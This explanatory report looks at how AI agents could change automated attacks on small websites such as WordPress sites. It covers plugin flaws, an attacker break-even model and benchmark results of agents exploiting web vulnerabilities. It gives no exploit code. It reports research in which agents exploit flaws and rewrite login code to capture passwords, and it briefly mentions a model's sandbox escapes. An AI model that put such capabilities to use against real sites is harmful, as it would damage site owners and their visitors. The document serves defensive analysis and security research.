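# AI-enabled automated attacks on websites: what the evidence shows about the threat to small sites

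## How small websites are built, maintained and attacked

An automated attack on a website is an attempted break-in carried out mostly by software. A program looks for sites that run a particular piece of faulty code, sends each one the same hostile request, and leaves something behind wherever the request succeeds. Criminals have worked this way for more than twenty years. AI agents are newer. An agent is a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, that uses tools and takes many steps towards a goal with little human direction. Much as a human attacker does, it can read source code, write a program, run it, look at the error and try again.

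In this report, a small site is one that a person, small business, club or public body runs without dedicated security staff. Most owners of small sites use a content-management system (CMS), such as WordPress, Joomla or Drupal, which lets them run a website without writing its code. They extend it with plugins, which are add-ons that usually come from third parties. Because many sites run the same software, one flaw, such as the WordPress flaw of July 2026, can expose a vast number of them on the same day.

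### The layers of a small site

A visitor to a bakery's website sees a few pages and perhaps an order form. The site runs on several layers of software, and a different party maintains each one.

| Layer | What it does | Who writes the fixes | Who normally installs them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosting | Provides the computer, often one that many sites share, with its operating system and network connection | Operating-system makers | The hosting company |
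| Server software | Delivers pages, stores data and runs PHP, the programming language of WordPress | The projects behind each program | The hosting company, though the owner often chooses the PHP version |
| CMS core | Handles pages, users and logins | The CMS project | The owner, or an automatic update |
| Plugins | Add forms, shops, backups and much else | Thousands of separate authors | The owner, or an automatic update |
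| Theme | Sets the site's appearance, with code of its own | The theme's author | The owner, or an automatic update |

The division of this work varies, since some hosting companies sell plans on which they update the CMS as well, and hosted builders such as Shopify, Wix and Squarespace maintain both the servers and the site software. Colorlib's *CMS Market Share 2026* (2026), a compilation by a seller of WordPress themes, notes that these vendors handle security for their customers. On an ordinary WordPress site, the bakery's owner may not realize that they are in effect the system administrator.

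The plugin layer has the most separate products. WordPress's public directory holds more than 70,000 plugins, by Colorlib's count, and their authors range from companies with security teams to volunteers who have stopped working on them. A few are very widely used. According to W3Techs' *Usage statistics and market share of WordPress* (2026), in August 2026 Elementor, a page-design tool, was on 31.4% of WordPress sites, and WooCommerce, a shop plugin, was on 19.8%. WordPress then ran on 41.1% of all websites, so Elementor was on about one website in eight.

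### How much of the web runs on WordPress

Press figures for WordPress's share of the web range from about a third to more than half, mostly because they use different denominators. On 24 August 2026, *Usage statistics and market shares of content management systems*, from the survey service W3Techs, the usual source, put WordPress on 40.7% of all websites and 58.9% of those with a content management system (CMS) that W3Techs could identify. The higher figure excludes the 30.9% of websites with no recognised CMS. Joomla was on 1.2% of all websites and Drupal on 0.7%.

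WordPress's share of websites is falling quickly. *WordPress Market Share Falls to 38.3%* (Dubey, 2026) cites W3Techs figures from 29 November, when 38.3% of all websites and 57.3% of those with a known CMS used WordPress. A year earlier, about 43% of all websites did. Dubey thinks most of the loss comes from small brochure-style sites whose owners have moved to site builders or to plain pages with no CMS. That would fit the growth in sites without a CMS, though W3Techs' totals do not show which owners left.

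*WordPress powers 30% of the web in 2026* (2026), by the plugin vendor GravityKit, gives a lower figure of 30.36%. It uses the October crawl from the HTTP Archive, a project that regularly crawls millions of pages. The archive counts subdomains as separate sites, while W3Techs counts them as part of one site. The archive's sample of roughly 8.5 million sites also includes only those with enough traffic from Chrome users to measure, which leaves out many small sites. W3Techs is probably the better guide for businesses like the bakery, although it too starts from a list of popular sites.

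Censys, a company that scans the public internet, found more than 59 million web entities running WordPress in June 2026, on about a million internet addresses (*Why Are WordPress Sites Still Running EOL PHP?*, 2026; "EOL" is end of life, meaning versions that no longer get fixes). A site that can be reached under several names may count more than once, so the number of separate sites is presumably smaller, though still in the tens of millions on any plausible reading.

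### New flaws and late updates

Flaws that outsiders can exploit are of two kinds. A zero-day has no fix yet because the software's maker does not know about it or has not repaired it. A known flaw, or n-day, is already public and usually has a fix that many sites have not installed. Many flaws get a CVE, a uniquely numbered entry in the public catalogue of known software flaws.

Patchstack's *State of WordPress Security In 2026* (2026) reports 11,334 new flaws in WordPress software during 2025, 42% more than in 2024, based on data to 25 February 2026. Plugins accounted for 91% of them and themes for 9%. WordPress core had six, all low priority. Patchstack, which sells protection for WordPress sites, judged 4,124 of the flaws (36%) serious enough to need a protective rule. It judged 1,966 (17%) likely to attract mass exploitation, in which attackers use automated tools to try one exploit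 on every reachable site that might be vulnerable.

The number of flaws discovered depends on how hard people look, so the 42% figure does not measure how much worse the code got. Patchstack searched harder in 2025, with a focus on paid-for plugins and themes, whose code outside researchers cannot easily obtain. It attributes much of the rise in severe flaws to these products. Patchstack also does not explain how it counts flaws. Still, the order of magnitude seems right. The *Quarterly WordPress Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) from Wordfence, a competitor of Patchstack, lists 2,738 new flaws in the first three months of 2026, a pace of about 11,000 a year.

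Patchstack found that developers had no fix ready for 46% of the 2025 flaws when those flaws became public, so even the most diligent site owners had nothing to install. The usual stopgap is a web application firewall (WAF), a filter that inspects requests to a website and blocks those that look like attacks. A virtual patch is a firewall rule that blocks attacks on one particular flaw until the software is fixed.

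Even when a fix exists, someone has to install it. People often quote Censys figures showing that only 14% of WordPress sites run the latest version and over 70% run outdated PHP. Both figures come from a small and unusual group, the roughly 316,500 sites that displayed their WordPress and PHP versions to a scanner, or about half of one percent of the 59 million WordPress entities. About 44,000 of these sites ran WordPress 7.0, the newest release, and about 94,000 ran a current version of PHP. The most common PHP version was 7.4, which ran on more than a fifth of the sites even though official support for it had ended in November 2022.

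Hiding version numbers is a common precaution, so the sites that display them probably have less careful owners than average. The 14% was also measured early. W3Techs' *Historical trends in the usage statistics of WordPress version 7 for websites* (2026) begins on 1 June 2026, the same month as Censys' count, when many owners had barely had time to install the release. By 11 August W3Techs found some release of version 7 on 55.4% of WordPress sites, and Colorlib gives 69% for October. Neither figure measures how many sites had the latest patch within version 7. Most sites therefore get a new version of the CMS core within months, but 7.4% of WordPress sites, or about 3% of all websites, were still on version 5 or older in August.

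The PHP figure is stronger evidence. Support for that version ended in 2022, so a recent release can't explain why sites still use it. But a site running an old PHP version isn't necessarily vulnerable, because some operating-system vendors keep patching old versions themselves. Censys found that among sites that showed their version of Yoast SEO, a popular search-ranking plugin, fewer than 22% had the newest release, which was at most five weeks old. 40% had one of the two newest releases.

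To explain why owners delay updates, Censys points to forum complaints about updates that break sites, and to the difficulty of upgrading PHP across several versions at once. Some owners were holding off on WordPress 7.0 because they distrusted its new AI features. Forum posts are thin evidence, but the reasoning is easy to follow. An update that breaks a bakery's order form costs it money immediately, whereas an unpatched flaw usually costs nothing, though it can cost a great deal if an attacker exploits it.

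Attackers rely on the delay. Of the ten flaws they tried most often in 2025 against sites protected by Patchstack, only four dated from that year, and two dated from 2023.

### The stages of an automated attack

In every large campaign, attackers have to find a flaw, make a reliable exploit, locate sites, attack them, and profit from the access. Before language models, they had automated some of these steps almost completely and others hardly at all.

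Finding flaws took skill. Researchers and criminals read a plugin's code, or compared the versions before and after an update to see what the developer had repaired. They had tools that search code for dangerous patterns and tools that feed a program random input, but these raise many false alarms and do poorly on the flaws most typical of plugins. The largest class in Wordfence's count for early 2026, with 753 of the 2,738 flaws, was missing authorization, where a plugin lets a visitor do something without checking whether that visitor has permission. Every line of the code can look correct, so noticing the missing check requires understanding what the function is for.

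An exploit is code or a procedure that uses a flaw to do something the software should forbid. Making a reliable one also required people, since sites differ in version, settings and hosting, and a method that works on a test machine may fail on half of the real sites. Once someone had published a working exploit, though, others could run it without understanding it, and collections of ready-made exploits have circulated since the early 2000s. The time to exploit is the interval between a flaw's disclosure and its first observed use in an attack, although sources define both ends differently. "Observed" often means that the attack reached a firewall or a honeypot, a decoy system that researchers set up to record attacks.

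Attackers automated both finding and attacking websites long before AI agents existed. A CMS leaves recognisable traces in the pages it produces, which W3Techs uses to count sites and attackers' scripts can use to find them. In December 2004, the Santy worm used Google to find forums running phpBB, then broke into them and defaced them, with no human choosing the targets. In October 2014, eight years before ChatGPT was released, attackers began exploiting a flaw in Drupal. The Drupal security team told owners to assume that their sites had been compromised unless they had installed the fix within seven hours of its announcement. In the first quarter of 2026, Wordfence's firewall, which covers more than 5 million sites, blocked or logged 9.1 billion exploit and probing requests, or roughly 20 per site per day.

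Attackers seeking profit seldom want the bakery's own data. They can make money from its visitors, its search ranking and its server. Monarx, a malware-detection company that supplied data for the Patchstack report, found that adware was the most common kind of malware on hacked WordPress sites in 2025. Other intruders fill pages with spam that only search engines see, to raise another site's ranking, or redirect visitors to phishing pages and fraudulent shops. On sites that take payments, they may plant a skimmer, a script that copies card details at the checkout. Some install a webshell, a hidden file that lets them control the server, and either use it themselves or sell the access to other criminals. Monarx also found that uploaders, small scripts for bringing in more malware later, nearly doubled in June 2025 and stayed at that level. It takes this as a sign that attackers want lasting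 access, though its figures don't measure how many of them resell it.

Other intruders have no visible way of making money from their attacks. In June 2026, Censys counted more than 900 sites whose pages bore the message "Hacked By MR.GREEN" and nothing else of note. The campaign goes back to at least 2020.

Much of this is invisible to the victim. The dominant malware families in Monarx's data show clean pages to site owners and security scanners while they serve spam or redirects to everyone else. Wordfence found malware on 474,000 sites in the first quarter of 2026, and counts of that sort can only include the infections that somebody's scanner recognised. (Wordfence's report gives two incompatible growth rates for the figure, so only the level is usable.)

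### What uplift means

Because so much is already automated, the use of AI in an attack is weak evidence of how much the AI contributed. That contribution, called uplift, is what attackers can do with AI beyond what they could do with other resources, such as search engines, public exploit code, ordinary scanners and hired help, which already set a high baseline.

Uplift is the difference between what attackers achieve with AI and what they would have achieved without it. Suppose a criminal group uses an AI agent to break into 1,000 sites in a week. If the group would have broken into 950 using a published exploit and an ordinary script, the uplift is 50 sites. If it could not have obtained a working exploit without the agent, the uplift is all 1,000. The victims' server logs might look identical in both cases, so telling them apart requires a comparison with the same attackers working without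 AI for the same time against the same targets.

Comparing break-ins from one year to the next is a poor way to measure how much AI helps attackers. Break-ins could rise because researchers published 42% more flaws, even if AI played no part in the attacks, or stay level because better defences offset the help AI gave attackers. That help also varies by attacker. A novice may gain an ability that was out of reach before, while an expert who could have written the exploit anyway saves an afternoon. The time saved hardly matters to an attacker with a single target, but it matters far more to one who has thousands of possible targets, each worth a few dollars, and has been ignoring most plugin flaws because exploiting them earned too little to justify the work.

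## The economic argument: what cheaper attacks would change

Whether anyone attacks a flaw depends on money as well as skill. Researchers worked out most of the economics before language models could write usable code, to explain why so many people who were careless about security came to no harm.

### Why many weak targets escape

Florêncio and Herley, in *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011), began with the fact that most internet users neglect security advice and still get through the year unharmed. There are far too few attackers to study every user until they find a weak spot, so the idea that security is only as good as its weakest link doesn't predict how often people are robbed. An attacker who works at scale picks a method, tries it on many people and earns the average return. He can't tell in advance who will succumb, so his income from the successful attacks has to cover the cost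 of the failed ones.

One of their examples is a bank customer whose password is the name of their dog. Suppose that 1% of customers do this, and that software can discover the dog's name for 1% of customers and the bank username for 1%. If these are independent, the attack works on one customer in a million. If a hundred attackers try it, they all get into the same account and have to share the contents. The password is terrible, but its owner is probably safe from this attack because too few other people are exposed in the same way.

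Florêncio and Herley wrote about personal accounts, but their reasoning also applies to websites. Attackers may ignore a bakery's badly flawed booking plugin for years if only a few hundred other sites use it.

In *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025) use a "toy" model in which an attack is worth the profit per victim times the number of victims, minus the cost of finding the flaw and building the exploit. Obscure software is usually easier to break, but a program with a thousandth of the users costs more than a thousandth as much to attack. Human attackers have therefore concentrated on popular software. Carlini and colleagues argue that language models could lower costs enough to make the rest worth attacking.

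### The break-even point

A slightly fuller model separates the cost of preparing an attack from the cost of each attempt:

profit = N(pv − c) − F

The attacker breaks even when N = F / (pv − c), provided that pv is larger than c. N is the number of sites running the targeted software, and F is the fixed cost of finding a flaw and preparing a working exploit. Finding and trying one site costs c, and p is the share of attempts that succeed. A compromised site is worth v to the attacker, after the expense of making money from it.

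The amounts below are in invented units, chosen for easy arithmetic. If an average attempt brings in 0.07 and costs 0.02, it leaves 0.05 towards the fixed cost.

| Invented case | F | pv | c | Break-even number of sites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expensive exploit | 5,000 | 0.07 | 0.02 | 100,000 |
| Expensive exploit, free scanning | 5,000 | 0.07 | 0 | about 71,000 |
| Cheap exploit | 50 | 0.07 | 0.02 | 1,000 |
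| Cheap exploit, faster patching | 50 | 0.035 | 0.02 | about 3,300 |

Cutting F by 99% cuts the break-even number by 99%. If faster patching then halves p, the break-even number more than triples from that lower level, because each attempt still costs as much as before. If p fell by a little over 70%, the average attempt would cost more than it brought in, so the attack would lose money however many sites ran the software, even if the exploit were free.

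Assuming faster patching may be optimistic for small sites. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (Murphy and Stone, 2025) cites a UK government survey in which only 32% of businesses had a policy of applying security updates within two weeks. Attackers can also raise p by attacking sooner. In the model of mass attacks in *The Work‐Averse Cyberattacker Model* (Allodi, Massacci and Williams, 2021), the number of vulnerable systems shrinks exponentially as owners patch. If half the remaining owners patch each month, an exploit ready on the day of disclosure can reach twice as many vulnerable sites as one that takes a month to write. An agent that removed that month's delay would cancel the halving of p in the last row of the table.

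The hundredfold fall in F is an invented example, but a large fall is plausible. Fortune's *AI has made hacking cheap that changes everything for business* (2026) reports tests in which agents completed, for under $50 in model costs, tasks that would typically cost close to $100,000 in human research. Those agents had clear targets, which makes the work easier.

*Failure got cheap*, Luca Vauda's 2026 reply to Carlini and colleagues, emphasizes how many attempts an attacker can afford more than which software becomes worth attacking. The two ideas are compatible, since cheaper failure is one way for F to fall. If each try costs one unit and one in fifty yields a working exploit, the expected cost of an exploit is 50 units, even though the agent nearly always fails. Vauda warns against treating the tries as independent, because agents can build on what they learned in earlier runs. However,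 if the agent cannot do a necessary step at all, no number of tries will produce the exploit.

The formula also treats the defender's spending as fixed, whereas two models from 2026 let both sides choose how much to spend. In *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, the defender can spend just enough to deter the attack, which here would mean pushing pv below c. *The Adversarial Discount* finds that a defender who invests more also gives the attacker more reason to invest in AI, because there is more defence for that AI to wear down. The numbers in the first model are illustrative, and neither model is specifically about websites. Hosting companies, plugin authors and firewall vendors make most of these spending choices for a site like the bakery's.

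### Rarely used plugins

When the break-even number falls from 100,000 sites to 1,000, every plugin with a user base in that range becomes worth attacking if it has a suitable flaw. Until now, obscurity has partly protected these plugins. In *Vulnerability Research Is Cooked* (2026), Thomas and Erin Ptacek attribute part of that protection to "a scarcity of elite attention": skilled people studied browsers because they were valuable and prestigious targets, and left unglamorous software alone.

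Murphy and Stone predict that AI will end the "security by obscurity" of poorly defended organisations, because attacks will need less supervision and skill and will be harder to trace. They have in mind companies that human intruders hadn't bothered to attack. Small sites were never hidden in this way, since attackers' scripts probe them every day whatever their size. Among small sites, the argument applies best to those with rare or custom-made software, because a site with a flaw in a popular plugin already had little obscurity to lose.

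Some older evidence suggests that unpopular software protected its users. *Hacking is not random* (Vasek, 2014) found that web servers running outdated software were less likely to be compromised than those running up-to-date software. One possible explanation is that attackers prepared exploits for the versions that most sites ran. The finding is not a reason to avoid updating, because hacked WordPress sites whose owners then updated them were compromised again about half as often as the others.

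Carlini and colleagues ran the most direct test of the prediction. They gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet the source code of 200 Chrome browser extensions, each with fewer than 1,000 users. The model flagged flaws in 54, and the researchers confirmed 19 by hand, three of them high-severity. The run cost $270, or $90 per high-severity flaw, excluding the researchers' time.

They judged in May 2025 that such attacks were not yet worth the money. Companies with millions of users were paying an average of only $501 for reports of the same class of flaw, so one in an extension with a few hundred users was unlikely to be worth much to a criminal. At the time, the model could not reliably build exploits to confirm the flaws it found. Agents can now do much of that work, so the expensive part of the experiment has become cheaper.

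Only one of the developers they contacted replied and fixed the flaw. This matters for p because faster patching helps users of plugins that are still maintained, but an abandoned plugin may never get a patch.

If the break-even number fell, attackers could start exploiting many more plugins without a comparable rise in hacked sites. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the most popular plugin is on 10 million sites, the second on half as many, the third on a third as many, and so on. Then 100 plugins have at least 100,000 sites each, and 10,000 plugins have at least 1,000. Lowering the break-even number from 100,000 sites to 1,000 would make a hundred times as many plugins worth attacking, but the total number of installations would only rise from about 52 million to 98 million. The number of newly exposed sites would be smaller than that increase, since many sites with a rare plugin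 also have a popular one.

Attackers also won't necessarily go after everything that has become profitable. With the cheap exploit, attacking a plugin used on a million sites earns 49,950 units, while attacking one used on 2,000 sites earns 50. A group with time for only a few campaigns would still choose popular software. Competition has the opposite effect because, as Florêncio and Herley point out, attackers who break into the same target have to share its value. If four groups shared every site in the example, each would bring in 0.0175 units per attempt and spend 0.02. Even the most popular plugin would then lose them money, and a neglected plugin with no rival attackers would become more attractive.

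Forecasting models differ on where attackers would direct the extra effort. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) estimates that AI will increase the total number of attacks because each attacker will make more attempts and new attackers will join. It also considers attackers who use AI to move from small victims to larger, richer ones, which would somewhat reduce the threat to small sites. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) raises the possibility that attack volume will come to depend on AI capabilities rather than the number of attackers, who would then have less need to choose between large and small targets. However, its model assumes that AI gives defenders no benefit, so its harm estimates don't subtract the harm that AI would help them prevent.

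### Scanning, old flaws and getting paid

Sceptics can fairly say that attacking many sites was already nearly free. Herley explained in 2010 that the rewards of attacks at scale grow in proportion to the number of targets, while the costs grow more slowly, so "you attack everyone as often as possible".

Scanning already costs very little, as Threatpost's *The Economics of Targeted Attacks* reported, so AI can't save much on it. In the table, making scanning free lowers the break-even number for an expensive exploit only from 100,000 sites to about 71,000. The case for a changed threat depends instead on F, the cost of the exploit. Cheap scanning strengthens that case, because if each attempt cost 0.06 instead of 0.02, even the cheap exploit would need 5,000 sites to break even.

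Attackers may also not need new exploits while old ones still work. Allodi and colleagues tested their model on two million attack signatures recorded by the security company Symantec. As the model predicted, mass attackers mostly used one flaw per software version, preferred simple flaws and were slow to take up new ones. An earlier version of the work, *The Work-Averse Attacker Model* (Allodi and Massacci, 2015), found that attackers used an exploit for two years before replacing it. The age of the flaws on Patchstack's 2025 list suggests that attackers are still slow to replace exploits.

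In the break-even model, a new exploit therefore earns money only from sites that the attacker's existing exploits miss. If a plugin is on 2,000 sites and old flaws already open 1,200 of them, the new exploit adds 800, too few to cover even the lower fixed cost. Still, Allodi and colleagues attribute the delay to the large fixed cost of developing exploits, so by their reasoning attackers should switch to new exploits sooner as that cost falls. The owners with the most to lose would then be those who have patched everything else but depend on one obscure plugin.

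The objection I find hardest to dismiss

 concerns what happens after the break-in. Murphy and Stone note that gaining access is not itself the damaging part of an attack, and it isn't the profitable part either. Suppose a group can make money from 5,000 sites a month and already controls that many. A cheaper exploit saves it some preparation but adds no victims. If many groups try to sell access to the same few buyers, v falls, and in the example a fall of a little over 70% would make every campaign unprofitable.

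How much this limits attackers depends on how they make money. Those who sell access need buyers, while adware needs little further work once it is on a site. AI could also make each site worth more to attackers. Carlini and colleagues had an agent alter the login code of five web applications, including WordPress, to capture passwords. The same instructions worked on all five at the first attempt, whereas a conventional attacker would have had to adapt the code to each.

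Such tailoring also costs money. In a collection of half a million emails from the energy company Enron, language models found over 600 passwords, about twice as many as a conventional search tool, but they cost $60 to $100 to run, compared with $1.50 for the tool. A bakery's website with a handful of user accounts may yield too little to cover even a small extra bill.

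## Laboratory tests of AI agents against web applications

Laboratory tests provide the most direct evidence about F, the fixed cost of an exploit in the break-even model. Researchers install faulty software on an isolated computer, give an agent a goal such as logging in as the administrator, and record how often it succeeds and how much it spends. The tests provide much weaker evidence about p, the share of attempts that succeed against real sites, because the agent normally attacks a single copy of the software with nobody defending it.

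### Early tests on known flaws

*LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (Fang, Bindu and colleagues, 2024) tested AI agents on 15 publicly documented flaws. Three were in WordPress plugins and one involved the shop plugin WooCommerce, but others were in container software and Python packages, so this was only partly a test of websites. The researchers gave each agent the public description of the flaw, a terminal and web access. They allowed it five tries and checked by hand whether the exploit worked.

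With OpenAI's GPT-4, the agent exploited 13 of the 15 flaws, or 87%. With nine other models, it exploited none. Two open-source vulnerability scanners also found nothing, although several targets were of a type they could not scan. When the researchers withheld the description, GPT-4 correctly identified five flaws but exploited only one, so it had difficulty exploiting flaws as well as finding them.

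The 87% figure is the share of flaws exploited in at least one of five tries, whereas a single try worked 40% of the time. The higher figure is more relevant to mass exploitation, because an attacker can fail four times on a private test copy of the software and then use the working exploit from the fifth try on every site that runs it.

Fang and colleagues estimated that a working exploit costs $8.80 with an AI agent and $25 with a human expert. They assumed the expert would need half an hour at $50 an hour, which looks low. For *CVE-Bench*, Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues (2025) spent 5 to 24 hours on each flaw, though that included building the test site. At the same rate, that time would cost $250 to $1,200.

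CVE-Bench contains 40 flaws in free, open-source web software. All the flaws were rated critical and published within six weeks in May and June 2024. Twelve are in content-management software, including one in Tutor LMS, a WordPress plugin for online courses. The Tutor LMS flaw is a missing-authorization flaw, the most common class in Wordfence's count. An agent succeeds if it achieves any of eight outcomes, such as reading a protected database table or taking the site down. Zhu and colleagues ran each agent with and without the public description of the flaw.

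The paper reports its results inconsistently. In its results section, the best agent succeeded on 25% of the flaws with the description and 13% without it, given five tries, but the introduction gives 13% as the best result with the description. *CyberEvolver* (2026), a later paper on self-improving attack agents, lists 12.5% with the description. By any of these figures, agents running GPT-4o failed on at least three-quarters of the flaws.

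That is far below the 87% of a year earlier, even though GPT-4o was the newer model. The drop probably reflects differences between the tests more than differences between the models. The flaws were different, and Zhu and colleagues stopped each run after 30 steps, whereas one of the successful runs in the 2024 experiment took 100. One agent did better without the descriptions because it found easier ways in than the flaw the researchers had in mind. The grading software accepted any route to a listed outcome, as a criminal would.

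By February 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex had reached 90% on CVE-Bench, according to *CyberEvolver*. OpenAI apparently used 34 of the 40 tasks and the original version of the benchmark, in which a later audit found problems with the grading. The maintainers have since corrected these and tightened one criterion for success. The vulnerabilities in the tasks were also about 20 months old by then, so the model's training data may well have included descriptions of them. Still, the rise from at most 25% to 90% in 11 months is probably too large for these problems to explain fully.

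### Reproducing 80 flaws from source code

*LLM Agents for Automated Web Vulnerability Reproduction* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, October 2025) tested AI agents on a longer task. The agents received the source code and public description for each of 80 web flaws. For each flaw, they had an hour and $5 to build a running copy of the application, locate the flaw and write an exploit that demonstrably triggered it. The researchers first screened 20 agents on three flaws, then tested the best three with models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The most successful combination, the OpenHands agent with Claude Sonnet 4, completed the whole task for 10% of the flaws in one try and 22.5% within three.

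Many of the failures happened before any hacking, when the agents had to build a working copy of the application. No combination managed this more than 38.8% of the time. The best agent did not complete the whole task for any of the SQL injection flaws, which let an attacker slip commands to a site's database. But in a separate test on 12 such flaws, the same agent triggered 67% when the researchers supplied a login token, 50% when it had to log in by itself, and 8% when it received no help with logging in.

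For a site like the bakery's, the 22.5% is probably too low. The victim's website is already running, and an attacker can install a test copy of WordPress with a free plugin in minutes. PHP, the language WordPress is written in, also had the highest success rate of the six languages in the study, at 38.9%. Liu and colleagues attribute this to PHP's simplicity and to the many PHP exploits in the models' training data.

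A flaw that requires an account is harder to exploit on a stranger's site than in a laboratory test where researchers give the agent a login token. But many plugin flaws need no account, and some sites let anyone register.

### A retest on 30 web challenges

Researchers often test agents on capture-the-flag challenges instead of real software. Each challenge is a deliberately vulnerable program that hides a secret string, the flag, which a player is supposed to reach only by breaking in. Several teams have reported that agents solve these challenges nearly as well as people do.

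In *Autonomous LLM Agents & CTFs* (May 2026), Bouchari, Boffa and colleagues checked this on 30 challenges covering 14 classes of flaw. The challenges came from XBOW, a public set of 104 web challenges whose makers do not release the official solutions. The researchers solved all 30 by hand to see where each agent went wrong. Each agent received only the address of the vulnerable site and had to return the flag.

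GPT-4.1 solved 9 of the 30 challenges. GPT-5 solved 19, and so did Claude Code, Anthropic's general-purpose coding agent, running Claude Opus 4.5. GPT-5 had three runs at each challenge and Claude Code had one, so the equal totals don't show equal ability. With the simplest agent software, GPT-5 solved 12 challenges in all three runs. With software in which one part planned the attack and another reviewed each step, it solved 16 in all three runs, but no more challenges overall.

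The elaborate version identified the flaw in 23 of the 30 challenges and exploited it in 19 of those. In 2024, GPT-4 had exploited only one of the five flaws it identified without help.

Some of the remaining failures came from the test setup. The agents recognised every case of cross-site scripting, in which an attacker's code runs in a visitor's browser, but could not demonstrate the attack because they had no browser. Liu and colleagues had also banned browsers. Agents in ordinary use now routinely operate browsers, so both studies' results for this flaw are too low.

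Other failures reflected the models' limits. The agents consistently missed flaws in business logic, where every function works as written but a visitor can combine them in a way the owner never intended, such as using the same discount twice. They looked for familiar technical mistakes without considering the site's purpose, so they could also overlook missing authorization in plugins.

In *What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?*, Deng, Liu and colleagues (2026) reached a much higher score of up to 91% on all 104 XBOW challenges, using the same Opus 4.5 model. (Penetration testing means attacking a system, with its owner's permission, to find weaknesses.) Their agent had 38 security tools and kept estimating whether a line of attack was worth continuing. The best existing agent they compared it with reached 61%.

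Part of the gap between 63% and 91% may come from the choice of challenges, since Bouchari and colleagues deliberately spread theirs across many classes of flaw. But the scores of 61% and 91% came from the same 104 challenges. A score therefore depends on both the model and the software around it, and attackers can choose whichever combination works best. A low score may only mean that nobody has yet built good software around the model.

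### Scores from 2026

Of the four widely used benchmarks below, only CVE-Bench consists of web software. The others contain flaws in browsers, operating systems and other programs. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes CyberGym as a set of 1,507 flaws in open-source projects, which agents have to reproduce. According to the security vendor MindFort, ExploitBench covers 20 severe flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Chrome. Anthropic says ExploitGym contains 898 flaws that developers have already fixed, some in V8 and others across many open-source projects.

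The CyberGym score below comes from Neowin's *OpenAI's new GPT-5.5-Cyber tops Claude Mythos 5 in vulnerability benchmark*. The perfect ExploitBench score comes from OpenAI's model announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*. The last two rows come from noze's article *GPT-6 Astra*, which reproduces OpenAI's table of results.

| Benchmark | Targets | Score | Model and date |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-Bench, original version | 40 critical flaws in web software | 90% | GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026 |
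| CyberGym | 1,507 flaws in open-source projects | 85.6% | GPT-5.5-Cyber, June 2026 |
| ExploitBench | 20 severe flaws in V8 | 100% | GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 |
| ExploitBench, June–August 2026 version | A later version of the same test | 39% | GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 |
| ExploitGym | 898 fixed flaws in open-source projects, V8 and operating-system kernels | 42.4% | GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 |

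Even these scores lag behind what the best models can do. Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026 and reported that it was better at finding flaws than its predecessor (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*).

AI agents have improved quickly on these tests. When CyberGym appeared in 2025, the best agent reproduced 17.9% of the flaws at one of the benchmark's difficulty levels. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that scores on several older benchmarks were so close to the maximum that they hid real differences between models, which then showed up on ExploitBench and ExploitGym. Scores on ExploitBench have since reached the maximum.

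GPT-6 Astra's drop from 100% to 39% on the later version of ExploitBench is harder to interpret. If that version uses flaws from the months in its name, they are unlikely to have been in the model's training data, and less would have been written about them. The newer flaws could also be harder. The 39% is more informative for an owner deciding how quickly to patch, because the owner needs to know how well an agent handles a newly announced flaw.

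These results don't transfer directly to plugins. Exploiting a modern browser engine usually means defeating protections built specifically to stop it, while many plugin flaws come down to a missing check in a few lines of PHP. An agent that can exploit a browser engine should seldom fail to write an exploit for a plugin flaw of this kind. This is an inference, and the only web score in the table is ten months old.

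Most attackers cannot use the most capable models. OpenAI measured Astra's highest security scores without the public version's safeguards, noze notes, and it released GPT-5.5-Cyber only to verified defenders. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity, while organisations have to apply for Mythos. The top scores therefore overestimate what a criminal can do today with an ordinary subscription, by an amount that depends on how well the safeguards work.

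### Known flaws, unknown flaws and defended sites

Reproducing a known flaw is the easiest task attackers face. The public entry lists the software, the affected versions and the type of mistake, and for open-source software the developer's fix shows which lines changed. The attacker knows the flaw is real and can practise on a private copy until the exploit works. Most benchmarks measure some form of this task, and agents score highest on it. Attacks on small sites also usually exploit known flaws.

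The main difference in searching for an unknown flaw is that there may be nothing to find. In a summary of Epoch AI's work, jc-aiwiki notes that most security benchmarks test whether agents can build exploits, and almost none cleanly tests whether they can find flaws. The CVE-Bench runs without descriptions come close, but every program in CVE-Bench and every XBOW challenge has a critical flaw. An agent searching real plugins would spend much of its budget on code with no serious flaw, so its success rate would be lower, and its cost per flaw higher, than in these tests.

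An AI agent that is good at finding flaws is not necessarily good at exploiting them. Anthropic reported in July 2026 that Claude Opus 5 had become better at identifying flaws but remained substantially behind Claude Mythos 5 at exploiting them. GPT-6 Astra can apparently do both. According to MindFort, the model found two previously unknown flaws in tests before its release and combined them into one attack. To learn how often agents do this in real website software, researchers would need to have them search that software, because a benchmark built on known flaws can't measure it.

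Live sites have obstacles that laboratory tests usually leave out. The owner may have already fixed the vulnerability, the site's settings may differ from those of the test copy, and a firewall may block the request. Failed attempts also leave records, and a hosting company can cut off an attacker who makes too many. Some targets in PACEbench, a 2025 benchmark, were behind a web application firewall, and He and colleagues report that every agent scored zero on those tasks.

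That result is old, but more recent tests also show weaker performance against defences. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside evaluation of the model, reports 100% success on individual challenges in finding and exploiting flaws, up from 85% for OpenAI's previous model. Astra scored 52% on evasion challenges, almost the same as the previous model. None of its attacks on fully hardened targets succeeded.

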